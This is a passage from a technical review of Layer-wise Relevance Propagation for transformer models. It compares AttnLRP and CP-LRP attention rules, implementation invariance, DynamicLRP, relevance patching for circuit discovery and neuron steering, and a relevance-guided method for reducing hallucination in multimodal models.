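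Results from other fields also vary by model. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) selected LRP rules for three models of gene activity in cells by masking genes in order of relevance. Constant attention weights were selected for a model built on Gemma 2, but not for one built on Pythia or for a third model, scGPT. For vision transformers, *HiLRP* (2026) reports that AttnLRP's softmax rule locates objects better on ViT-B but keeps only .29 of the relevance, against .82 with constant weights. HiLRP holds the weights constant so that the relevance shares add up to the logit, although this makes the maps less precise. This result describes a trade-off for users more than it supports one view of attention, because neither localization nor conservation measures faithfulness.

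### How much of AttnLRP's gain comes from attention

The largest reported difference between the methods is the rise from .50 to .96 on the Mixtral reading questions. Achtibat and colleagues call this a 46% improvement, but it is a gain of 46 percentage points, or 92% relative to .50.

Their step-by-step replacement of the rules also covered the overlap measure and Flan-T5-XL. The table shows how much each step added.

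| Model and measure | Gain from attention rules | Gain from gated blocks | Gain from routers | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7b, top token | .20 | .08 | .18 | .46 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, overlap | .13 | .04 | .15 | .32 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | 1.64 | 1.44 | – | 3.08 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, IMDB | 0.37 | 0.41 | – | 0.78 |
| Flan-T5-XL, top token | .04 | – | – | .04 |

On Mixtral and LLaMa 2, the attention rules account for 41% to 53% of the gain. For Flan-T5-XL, Achtibat and colleagues report only the attention step, which added 4 percentage points. CP-LRP already found the answer for 90% of the questions on that model, which left little room for improvement but also shows that a method can hold attention weights constant and do well on a retrieval task.

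It is less clear why the same change in attention adds 20 points on Mixtral. Achtibat and colleagues always changed the attention rules first, while the gated blocks and routers still used CP-LRP's rules. AttnLRP's attention rules may have partly compensated for poor rules elsewhere. There is no run that uses AttnLRP in the gated blocks and routers but keeps attention weights constant. If such a run also scored close to .96, relevance for queries and keys would explain little of Mixtral's result. If it stayed near .76, the attention rules would account for the full 20 points.

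Even in the attention step, AttnLRP both sends relevance to queries and keys and halves the relevance that passes through the values. The halving compounds over layers. A path through the values of three successive attention layers receives an eighth of the relevance that CP-LRP gives it, while a path through the residual connections keeps its full share. This alone could change which token receives the most relevance. A simple control would halve the relevance of the values and discard the other half. If the control matched AttnLRP, the gain would come from weakening the paths through attention, not from explaining where the model attends.

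### Tasks that depend on the query

Relevance for queries and keys should matter most when one word determines which other word the model uses. In the earlier example with the prices of a house and a car, the word "car" in the question determines which of the two numbers the model uses. The same happens when a model copies from earlier text, such as when it reads "Ms Lind met Mr Voss. Later, Mr" and predicts "Voss". An attention head can do this by matching the query from the last "Mr" to the key at "Voss", which encodes that "Mr" came before it. The value at "Voss" then supplies the name. If the attention weights are treated as constants, all of this head's relevance goes to the position of "Voss" and none to the last "Mr", even though changing that "Mr" to "Ms" would probably change the prediction to "Lind".

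AttnLRP does well on the existing retrieval tests, but they provide no direct evidence that its scores for queries and keys are correct. On the reading questions, a method succeeds if its top token lies in the answer, which is the text that the values carry. Also giving relevance to the word "car" does not improve this score, and it lowers the overlap score, which counts every positive token outside the answer as an error. The subject–verb test likewise counts only the subject.

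A better test would compare the relevance scores with measured effects. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines the scores as faithful if they predict the effect of each intervention in a stated set to within a stated tolerance. For the price questions, the interventions could replace one word at a time with another that fits the sentence, such as "car" with "house" or one price with another. Unlike masking or zeroing tokens, this leaves ordinary text. The quantity to explain would be the logit of the correct price minus the logit of the other price.

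The experimenter can then split each effect into two parts. In the first run, the model processes the changed text but keeps the attention weights from the original text in every layer, so any change in the output must come through the values and the layers after them. In the second run, the model computes its attention weights from the changed text. The difference between the two outputs is the effect of changing where the model attends.

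CP-LRP should predict the results of the first run well, because both treat the attention weights as fixed, so the dispute is about the second run. If AttnLRP predicts the full effects better than CP-LRP on retrieval and copying, and its advantage shrinks on sentiment, that would be strong evidence for giving relevance to queries and keys. If AttnLRP does no better even when changing one question word reverses the answer, giving them relevance does little to help explain inputs. Both methods would need the same rules in all other layers, and the control with halved values should be run alongside them.

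The prompts should also vary in how concentrated the heads' attention is, because AttnLRP gives the query very little relevance when a head puts almost all its attention weight on one token. If AttnLRP failed only in such heads, that would be a reason to replace the softmax rule, but not to stop giving relevance to the query.

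## Whether the result depends on how the computation is written

LRP divides relevance one operation at a time, so its scores can depend on which operations a programmer uses to compute a function. For example, a programmer can write a softmax as one library call or as exponentials, a sum and a division. The predictions are the same, but LRP needs one rule in the first case and three in the second, so two people could get different explanations of the same prediction.

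### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. An attribution method satisfies implementation invariance if it always gives such networks identical scores. They argue that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the input features, and that this definition does not refer to the implementation. The property also matters in practice, because training a network with more parameters than its function needs can end at different parameter values that compute the same function, and the explanation should not depend on which values it reached. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) warns that without this property, the scores may reflect unimportant details of a model's structure.

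Gradients satisfy the requirement, because the chain rule gives the same derivative whatever the intermediate steps are. Sundararajan and colleagues show that LRP can violate it, using two networks that differ only in where they subtract 1:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x_1) − 1 − ReLU(x_2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x_1 − 1) − ReLU(x_2))

For x_1 = 3 and x_2 = 1, both networks output 1. If the inputs share all the relevance and the bias of −1 gets none, x_1 and x_2 receive 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. The epsilon rule, which lets the bias keep its share, gives them 3 and −1 in both. In networks of linear layers and ReLUs, this rule is the same as Gradient × Input, so its result does not depend on the implementation. LRP can depend on the implementation only where it departs from the gradient. AttnLRP departs from it at products, normalization layers and smooth activation functions.

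No LRP variant is likely to remove the problem completely. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a proof that only path methods always satisfy all four of these conditions: implementation invariance, scores that sum to the change in output, zero scores for unused inputs, and linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their scores). Path methods add up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Integrated Gradients uses a straight path and takes 20 to 300 gradient computations, whereas LRP needs one backward pass.

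### The same product with different brackets

You et al. prove that AttnLRP's equal split is not invariant to how a computation is written. Their example is the product 2 · 3 · 4 = 24, which a network can compute as (x_1·x_2)·x_3 or as x_1·(x_2·x_3). With the first grouping, x_3 receives half of the relevance, and x_1 and x_2 split the other half. With the second, x_1 receives half.

| Method | x_1 = 2 | x_2 = 3 | x_3 = 4 |
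|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (x_1·x_2)·x_3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, x_1·(x_2·x_3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Equal split, one product of three factors | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out, setting the factor to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The third row applies Achtibat and colleagues' rule for products of N factors. The rule agrees with Integrated Gradients only if the software treats the whole product as one operation.

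You et al. then looked for the same effect in a trained network. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so a network can compute either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV) and get the same output. They trained a one-layer linear-attention model to 85% accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST), which they shrank to 14 × 14 pixels and fed in as sequences of 196 tokens. They computed the model's explanations with both groupings, using the same weights, and compared them with leave-one-out (LOO) values, which they obtained by setting one pixel at a time to zero.

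| Method | Correlation between the two groupings | Correlation with LOO, first grouping | Correlation with LOO, second grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | −.37 | −.37 |
| AttnLRP | .79 | .07 | −.07 |

The two AttnLRP maps are similar because they combine the same three components. Computing (QKᵀ)V, as in ordinary attention, gives the values a weight of one half and the queries and keys a quarter each. Computing Q(KᵀV) instead swaps the weights of the values and queries and leaves the keys at a quarter.

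Integrated Gradients is perfectly invariant here and still disagrees with LOO, so invariance does not make an explanation faithful. An explanation that gave every pixel the same score would also be invariant. The correlation of −.37 is still surprising. If the network has no biases, its output is a sum of products of three pixel values, and Integrated Gradients is exactly a third of Gradient × Input. Removing one pixel out of 196 should then change the output by roughly the amount the gradient predicts. The negative correlation could come from biases or from rescaling each map to sum to one, which can reverse signs. The LOO columns are therefore weaker evidence than the .79.

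### Does this affect ordinary attention?

You et al. could not run this test on standard attention, because the softmax between QKᵀ and V prevents the regrouping. They suspect that standard attention has a similar problem but do not demonstrate it.

Many regroupings of the computation in a standard transformer are harmless. For example, a head can multiply its values by the output projection before or after averaging them. The projection is a constant matrix, so relevance passes through one split in either order.

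Mixture-of-experts models contain a product of three quantities that all depend on the input. In Mixtral 8x7b, the router weight p multiplies the output of a gated block, so an expert contributes p·W_3(a ⊙ b), where a and b are the block's two branches. Because W_3 is linear, a programmer could apply the router weight earlier and compute W_3((p·a) ⊙ b) instead. The output would be the same, but the router's share of relevance would fall from a half to a quarter, and b's share would rise from a quarter to a half. All three quantities come from the same token, so at this layer the change affects only how relevance is spread over the token's coordinates and how much the router's softmax absorbs, but the layers below then start from different scores.

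### Adding a constant to the logits

The softmax also has a redundancy, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves its output unchanged, as described in the previous section. You et al. do not work out how this shift affects AttnLRP's scores, but applying the softmax rule to the worked example shows the effect. In the table, adding 1 to both logits leaves the weights at 0.75 and 0.25 and the head's output at 1.25.

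| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original logit | 1.099 | 0 |
| Relevance of the original logit | 0.309 | 0 |
| Logit plus 1 | 2.099 | 1 |
| Relevance of the shifted logit | 0.590 | −0.281 |

The rule multiplies each logit by a factor, here 0.281 or −0.281, that depends only on the weights and their relevance. The factors in a row always sum to zero, so the shift moves relevance between logits without changing the total of 0.309.

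A bias in the key projection produces exactly this kind of shift, because the product of the query and the bias is the same for every key. BERT and GPT-2 have such biases. The softmax cancels their effect on the output, so training has no reason to prefer one value to another. They are an example of the unnecessary parameters that Sundararajan and colleagues had in mind. (Rotary encodings rotate the bias by a different angle at each position, so there the shift no longer cancels.)

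However, the shift does not affect the token scores. In the worked example, a key bias of 0.910 raises both logits by 1, and the keys become 1.910 and 0.910. The first key receives half of its logit's 0.590, or 0.295. The epsilon rule passes 0.154 of this to the token and leaves 0.141 with the bias. The second key receives −0.141, all of which stays with the bias. The query receives 0.295 − 0.141 = 0.154. Both tokens and the query therefore have the same scores as without the bias. This holds generally for the epsilon rule, since the softmax step is Gradient × Input, as Arras and colleagues point out.

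A key bias is therefore a problem when ranking individual keys or logits, which AttnLRP makes possible, but not when reading a heatmap of the input. In the previous section's example, where both logits were −10 or both were 10, the amount common to the logits did reach the token scores because it came from the tokens' own keys. Those were two different inputs to the same function, so the changed signs show a weakness of the gradient, not a dependence on the implementation.

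### Rules that favour positive contributions

Rules that dampen negative contributions can fail more drastically. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tests the image classifier VGG19 in a setup where some regions of the image have no connection to the class score. It adds neurons that collect positive contributions from these regions and cancel each other in the next layer. The network's output does not change, but LRP with the positive-only rule moves nearly all relevance to these regions.

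Suppose, for example, that a neuron receives 1 from real evidence, and 100 and −100 from two added neurons that have the same inputs, so its value is 1. The epsilon rule assigns all the relevance to the real evidence, because the added neurons' shares cancel at their common inputs. The positive-only rule ignores the −100 and assigns the real evidence 1/101, or about 1%. The gamma rule with γ = 0.05 assigns it 17%.

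The gamma rule's benefits in vision transformers can outweigh this risk. The example is also artificial and does not show that training produces such pairs of neurons. Still, the gamma rule could produce different relevance maps for two vision models that compute the same function, even if neither has attention layers.

### Three replies

LRP can be defended on the grounds that a trained model has one actual computation, which the explanation should describe. This argument is convincing for neurons but weaker for a heatmap of the input. Two networks with the same function can have entirely different neurons, so an explanation of internal features has to depend on the implementation. But even with fixed weights, the computation can change with the software. For example, FlashAttention processes the keys in blocks and corrects the normalization as it goes, whereas a plain implementation computes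 the whole softmax first. The LXT library avoids this particular difference by placing AttnLRP's modifications outside the attention function.

A second response is to merge operations before propagating relevance. In convolutional networks, batch normalization also made LRP depend on the implementation. Researchers solved this by merging it into the preceding convolution, which is possible because batch normalization uses fixed statistics after training. You et al. suggest merging larger attention blocks in a similar way but did not test this. Layer normalization and softmax depend on the current input, so they cannot be folded into fixed weights, and a merged block would need its own propagation rule.

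One candidate is to apply Integrated Gradients to the whole attention head, with zero as the reference for the query, keys and values. In the worked example, this assigns about 0.76 to the values and 0.24 each to the query and the first key. These add up to the full output of 1.25, so no relevance stays in the softmax. The result would not depend on how the software computes the head, but it would depend on the choice of reference and on where the merged block begins and ends. The method would also require several gradient computations per head.

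CP-LRP avoids the logit problem more simply. It gives the logits no relevance, so shifting them has no effect. It is also consistent for the product of three factors if the user decides in advance which factor carries the signal. If that factor is x_3, it receives all 24 units of relevance with either grouping. CP-LRP achieves this consistency by leaving the query and keys out of the explanation.

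### DynamicLRP

Most LRP software attaches rules to a model's modules, such as attention layers, and needs new code when an architecture changes. DynamicLRP, a method from December 2025, instead applies rules to the elementary operations that PyTorch records for computing gradients. It has rules for 47 operations, including additions, matrix products and exponentials.

PyTorch's record does not contain every number that LRP needs. At a residual connection that adds 3.75 and 1.25, the epsilon rule needs both summands to divide the relevance. The gradient of a sum is 1 for each summand, so PyTorch does not store them. DynamicLRP handles this with what its developers call a promise:

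1. At an operation with missing inputs, it creates a promise to divide the relevance later.
2. It continues backward along each branch and records the operations it passes until it finds a stored value.
3. From the stored values, it recomputes the missing inputs.
4. It then divides the relevance and sends it through the operations it had recorded.

Two branches can meet at an operation that is waiting for relevance from both. To avoid a deadlock, DynamicLRP looks ahead for the stored value without propagating relevance yet. Each operation still propagates relevance only once, so the running time grows with model size at the same rate as for an ordinary backward pass.

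The developers checked 15 architectures, including Llama 3.2, the speech model Whisper, and Mamba, which is a language model that does not use attention. DynamicLRP had rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 recorded operations, or 99.92%. This figure does not measure the quality of the explanations, which the developers measured on four models.

The most relevant token was in the marked answer for 93.7% of SQuAD v2 reading questions with RoBERTa-large and 95.1% with Flan-T5-large. The table compares image explanations.

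| Model and method | Perturbation score | Images per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
| ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |
| VGG16, LRP in the zennit library | 1.69 | 29.41 | 1.4 GB |
| VGG16, DynamicLRP | 1.77 | 21.79 | 2.3 GB |

DynamicLRP is about as faithful as the specialized software but uses more memory, and it is faster on only one of the two models. On ViT-B-16, the developers skipped the softmax and propagated relevance only through the last product in attention, so this result does not test operation-level rules for queries and keys.

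### Finer operations give more ways to differ

Working with elementary operations makes LRP easier to apply to new models but can make its results depend more on how the code is written. When RMSNorm is treated as one operation, it passes relevance through unchanged, so the coordinates 1 and 7 from the earlier example receive 0.2 and 1.4. But many language model implementations compute it with squares, a mean, a reciprocal square root and a multiplication. Applying the equal split to this multiplication would send half of the relevance, 0.8, to the scaling factor. The epsilon rule would then divide that half between the coordinates in proportion to their squares, 1 and 49. The coordinates would end up with 0.116 and 1.484, even though the function and the total relevance are the same.

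A softmax written out in elementary operations is riskier. The exponential of zero is 1, so passing relevance through the exponential unchanged can assign relevance to a logit of zero, which causes the instability described earlier. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* reports that LRP with the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful scores with sigmoid and softplus activations, which also have nonzero outputs at zero. DynamicLRP has a separate rule for the softmax, but it helps only if the model's code calls the softmax as a single operation.

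A program could also help to solve the problem by searching the recorded operations for known patterns and converting each one to a standard form before propagating relevance. It could merge chained products into one product with N factors, and replace a written-out softmax or RMSNorm with the single operation. DynamicLRP already reroutes or breaks up some combined operations when it prepares its graph, so this step would fit there. The scores would then be the same for all the rewritings the program recognizes, but could still differ for others.

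## Whether relevance finds the heads and neurons that matter

A single LRP pass scores every attention head and neuron as well as every input token. Researchers can test the head and neuron scores by switching off or replacing those components, without altering the text. If the scores are right, changing a component with high relevance should change the output, and changing one with low relevance should not.

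### Heads in a translation model

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues used LRP to rank the 48 attention heads in a translation model's encoder by how much each contributed to the logit of the most probable next word. In every layer, a few heads had far more relevance than the rest.

Many of these heads had a recognizable role. Positional heads put their largest attention weight on a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads linked grammatically related words. In a model trained on film subtitles, the best head for linking verbs to their subjects pointed from the verb to its subject in 77% of cases, compared with 45% for always picking the most common relative position. The most relevant head in the first layer pointed to the rarest words in the sentence.

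Voita and colleagues then removed heads using learned gates rather than the LRP ranking. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates, until almost every gate was fully open or fully closed. On one English–Russian dataset, closing 38 of the 48 gates lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. On the subtitles, closing 44 lowered it by 0.25. The positional and syntactic heads were the last to be removed.

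This supports the LRP ranking only indirectly, because it shows that two separate methods favoured heads with the same roles. The encoder also kept training while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could take over work from the removed ones. Relevance also mostly agreed with a simpler statistic, the average of a head's largest attention weight. The clear exception was the rare-word head, which had high relevance even though its attention was spread out.

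### Switching single neurons

The language model Phi-1.5 completed "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic", and Achtibat and colleagues changed this completion by intervening on individual neurons. They used AttnLRP to find relevant neurons in the feed-forward blocks, and interpreted each one from the prompts that activated it most. Neuron 3948 in layer 17 responded to words about cold, such as "freezing" and "winter", and neuron 5687 in layer 18 to words about sweets. When they switched off the cold neuron and activated the sweets neuron, the completion became "Candy Store". Activating a neuron for dry climates instead gave "Desert".

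The demonstration shows that these neurons can affect the output in the way their activating prompts suggest, but it is weaker evidence about the relevance scores. Only switching off the cold neuron tests whether a neuron with high relevance mattered for "Arctic". The sweets neuron had no obvious part in the original prediction, and activating it strongly enough might produce "Candy Store" whatever its relevance. A few selected examples also can't show how often the ranking is wrong, or whether plain gradients would have found the same neurons.

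### Activation patching and its approximations

Activation patching measures a component's effect by intervening on it. The experimenter runs the model on an original prompt and on a slightly different patch prompt. They then repeat the original run with one component's activation replaced by its activation from the patch run, and record the change in the output. This takes a separate forward pass for every component.

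Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once with gradients. Let a be a component's activation in the original run, a′ its activation in the patch run, and L the output measure, such as a difference between two logits. The estimate is

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ from LRP, defined so that the component's relevance is R(a) = a·ρ:

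effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ρ

They call this relevance patching, or RelP. When LRP runs as a modified version of Gradient × Input, ρ is the modified gradient. Both approximations need two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components the model has. If a′ is zero, the RelP estimate is −R(a), so a component's relevance is the predicted drop in the output when it is set to zero.

The earlier normalization example shows how LRP can improve the estimate. RMSNorm divides the coordinates 1 and 7 by 5, and the score is the sum of the results, 1.6. Suppose the patch run has the coordinates 7 and 1 instead. The score is still 1.6, so the actual effect is zero. The gradients at the original point are 0.168 and −0.024, and attribution patching predicts

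6 · 0.168 + (−6) · (−0.024) = 1.152

With the denominator held constant, both coefficients are 0.2, and RelP correctly predicts zero because the two vectors have the same length. If the patch instead doubled both coordinates, the true effect would again be zero. The gradient would predict this correctly, but RelP would predict 1.6. RelP is therefore likely to do best when the two prompts differ in content but produce vectors of similar length.

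### How well RelP predicts the effects

Jafari and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification (IOI), a standard task in research on model internals. In a typical prompt, the model should complete "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". In the patch prompt, the two names swap roles. The table shows how each approximation, including attribution patching (AtP), correlates with activation patching over 100 prompt pairs.

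| Model | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP | Attention outputs, AtP | Attention outputs, RelP | Feed-forward outputs, AtP | Feed-forward outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | .753 | .968 | .979 | .962 | .195 | .992 |
| GPT-2 medium | .671 | .884 | .961 | .982 | .551 | .993 |
| GPT-2 large | .740 | .853 | .461 | .965 | .006 | .956 |
| Pythia-70M | .728 | .898 | .981 | .986 | .507 | .967 |
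| Pythia-410M | .695 | .874 | .879 | .903 | .501 | .948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | .684 | .922 | .933 | .965 | .717 | .981 |
| Qwen2-7B | .230 | .549 | .395 | .569 | .471 | .622 |
| Gemma2-2B | .391 | .769 | .942 | .956 | .910 | .952 |

RelP does better than plain gradients in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The gains are largest for the residual stream and the feed-forward blocks. For attention outputs, plain gradients already do well in most models, and on GPT-2 small they do slightly better than RelP.

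The weakest results are for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where RelP's correlations are only .55 to .62. One large model isn't enough to establish a trend, but the near-perfect results on GPT-2 may not carry over to larger models. The correlation also depends heavily on the few components with the largest effects. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching is unreliable for the first feed-forward block, and one such error can greatly lower the correlation even if most other estimates are good.

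Jafari and colleagues also searched Pythia-70M for circuits, small groups of components that together produce a behaviour, in this case subject–verb agreement. They used features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into more interpretable parts. They kept only the highest-scoring features, replaced all others with their average activations, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. RelP's circuits did about as well as those from Integrated Gradients, which needed 10 integration steps. About 100 features accounted for most of the performance, whereas it took roughly 1,500 individual neurons to account for half of it.

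### Shares of a score and effects of a change

RelP does not settle the dispute over attention, because Jafari and colleagues used neither the constant-attention rule nor AttnLRP's attention rules in their experiments. They list the constant-attention rule among the available LRP rules, but they changed the backward pass only at normalization layers, activation functions and gated feed-forward blocks, and left the plain gradient in attention.

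The worked example with one attention head shows why this can be a good choice for predicting the effects of interventions. The table shows how much the head's output actually changes when one quantity is set to zero, and how much each method predicts it will change.

| Quantity set to zero | Actual change | Plain gradient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | −0.75 | −0.618 | 0 | −0.154 |
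| Value of token 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 |

The plain gradient is closest in both rows. AttnLRP halves relevance at each product so that the shares add up, but the effects of separate interventions don't have to.

The situation changes when one component feeds both factors of a product. If its activation x is multiplied by itself, setting x to zero lowers the output by x². The gradient predicts a drop of 2x², while the equal split predicts the correct x². The best rule for attention may therefore depend on whether the researcher intervenes on a query, which affects one factor, or on an earlier component that affects queries, keys and values together. A direct test would repeat the IOI experiment with all three treatments of attention and report results separately for queries, values and earlier components.

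### Neuron circuits found with RelP

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since used RelP to find neuron circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 feed-forward neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a subject–verb agreement benchmark, and concludes that these neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as the features of sparse autoencoders. This is far fewer than the roughly 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M, so the size of a circuit seems to depend strongly on the model, the kind of neuron and the definition of success.

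Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons that represent individual steps, such as going from the city to the state, and changed the model's answer by steering them. This is stronger evidence than activating a neuron for an unrelated topic, because the intervention targets a step the model should need to answer the question.

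*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses RelP only to shortlist neurons, which then have to pass causal tests. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, all 18 neurons in the final circuit were among RelP's top 35. This result is partly circular, because a neuron that RelP left off the shortlist could not have entered the circuit. But Integrated Gradients also ranked all 18 in its top 35, and the two methods' top 50 lists shared 44 neurons. This agreement makes it less likely that the ranking is an artefact of the LRP rules, and suggests that RelP's main advantage here is that it needs less compute.

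The same study describes a choice that every such ranking involves, in which neither option is clearly unbiased. Its version of RelP gives too little weight to neurons whose contribution depends on later feed-forward blocks. The alternative can count the same effect twice, once for an early neuron and once for the later neuron that passes it on.

### Choosing neurons to steer a model

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, report a test where LRP's advantage is less clear. They look for neurons in attention heads that can make a model perform a task, such as translating English words into French, without any examples in the prompt. For each neuron, they take the average difference in activation between prompts with ten examples and prompts with none. They multiply this difference by an LRP-modified gradient to predict the neuron's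 effect, then select the neurons with the highest predictions. Unlike RelP, they also apply the half rule in attention.

One comparison isolates the effect of the LRP rules, because neurons are selected in the same way from plain gradients and from gradients modified by those rules. The table shows average accuracy over six tasks of each type, first for the plain gradient and then for the LRP version. The larger sets contain as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, between 2,560 and 4,096.

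| Neurons and type of task | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 3 (8B) | Gemma 3 (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, answer not in the prompt | .65 / .66 | .59 / .53 | .74 / .72 |
| 64, answer in the prompt | .56 / .73 | .51 / .65 | .78 / .74 |
| Larger set, answer not in the prompt | .85 / .84 | .60 / .80 | .85 / .88 |
| Larger set, answer in the prompt | .86 / .85 | .81 / .83 | .80 / .85 |

The modified gradient helps in only 7 of the 12 comparisons, although Ernst and colleagues write that it contributes consistently. The average gain is 4 percentage points, mostly from three large improvements.

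Adjusting the chosen neurons and their strengths step by step matters more. With 64 neurons, it raises accuracy by 14 to 34 points over the LRP selection alone, to between .86 and .98. When Ernst and colleagues tested some of the 16 neurons with the highest predicted effects on English–French translation, a few lowered the correct word's logit. Pairs of neurons also influenced each other's effects. A backward pass at a single point cannot capture these interactions, whichever LRP rules it uses.

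### Queries and keys matter more for components

Jantsch and colleagues used LTP, which uses AttnLRP's softmax rule, on a larger model. They scored all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the IOI task and compared the scores with activation patching on 200 prompts. The correlation was .80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only .39, but about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order means little. Among the heads with an effect, the rank correlation was .905 and every score had the correct sign.

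They also ranked heads and neurons together, then restored or removed the highest-ranked ones. On factual sentences, LTP scored 123.5, compared with 81.4 for attribution patching and 92.8 for ranking heads by the size of their activations. (Scores can exceed 100 because a model with only its helpful components may be more confident than the full model.) On IOI, however, ranking by activation size scored 92.9 and LTP scored 86.9.

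Varying LTP's weights gives the result most relevant to the dispute over attention. LTP's content paths run through the attention values and one branch of the gated feed-forward blocks. Its control paths run through queries, keys and gates, which determine what content gets through. On the factual sentences, token scores were most faithful with 50% to 70% of the weight on the content paths. Scores for heads and neurons were best with about 20% on the content paths and 80% on the control paths.

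This makes sense for heads that help a later head find the right token. If such a head acts only through the later head's query, a method that treats attention weights as constant gives it no relevance, even though removing it would change the answer. Treating the weights as constant may therefore be a greater problem for finding components than for highlighting input words. However, the 80% also includes the effect of the gates in the feed-forward blocks, which are control paths too.

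### Using relevance to reduce hallucination

Relevance can also guide an intervention while a model is generating text. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) uses it this way in models that answer questions about images or sound. These models sometimes describe objects that are not there, possibly because they rely too much on the text. The method, called LIME, is unrelated to the explanation method of the same name.

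Before producing each token, LIME computes the AttnLRP relevance of every input token. It then adds small adjustments to the keys and values in all layers and optimizes them to minimize

−(1/|P|) · Σ_(i in P) log( exp(R_i/τ) / Σ_k exp(R_k/τ) ) + λ·KL

P is the set of image or audio tokens, and the sum over k also includes the text tokens. The first term shifts relevance from the text to the image or sound. The second penalizes changes to the model's next-token probabilities, measured by their KL divergence from the original ones. The parameter τ controls how sharply the first term distinguishes between scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After seven optimization steps, the model produces its token and LIME discards the adjustments.

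On POPE, a test with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, LIME raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8% to 87.9%. The best competing method reached 87.0%. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gain was smaller, from 85.3% to 86.4%. LIME also reduced the share of sentences with an invented object in LLaVA's descriptions of whole images, from 52% to 42.7%. But the share of real objects mentioned fell too, from 75.2% to 72%, so part of the improvement may come from more cautious descriptions. For Qwen2-Audio, accuracy on questions about randomly chosen sounds rose from 56.2% to 63.4%.

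Allouche and Keshet then changed which tokens the method targets, using questions about objects that were present:

| Change in relevance | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 83.24 |
| Raised for random tokens | 83.35 |
| Raised for all image tokens | 90.44 |
| Raised for the object's region only | 92.12 |
| Lowered for all image tokens | 82.65 |
| Lowered for the object's region only | 79.82 |

The direction of the change matters, and the region that contains the object matters most. But the random control is less informative than it looks. LLaVA represents an image with several hundred tokens and the questions are short, so most of the random tokens were image tokens too. The control mainly lacks the systematic reduction of text relevance, which could be the real source of the gain. The test set is also unclear. If every correct answer were "yes", an accuracy of 83.24% would imply an F1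 score of about 90.9, but the paper reports 83.12.

These experiments show that AttnLRP relevance is a useful signal to optimize, but not that it is better than other signals. Showing that it is better would require running the same optimization with attention weights, Gradient × Input or CP-LRP. LIME is slow because it differentiates through the relevance computation. With seven steps, LLaVA produces 0.32 tokens per second instead of 3.02. On POPE questions about randomly chosen objects, LIME reaches 90.3% accuracy at this speed, while MemVR, a competing method that slows the model by only about 4%, reaches 88.5%.
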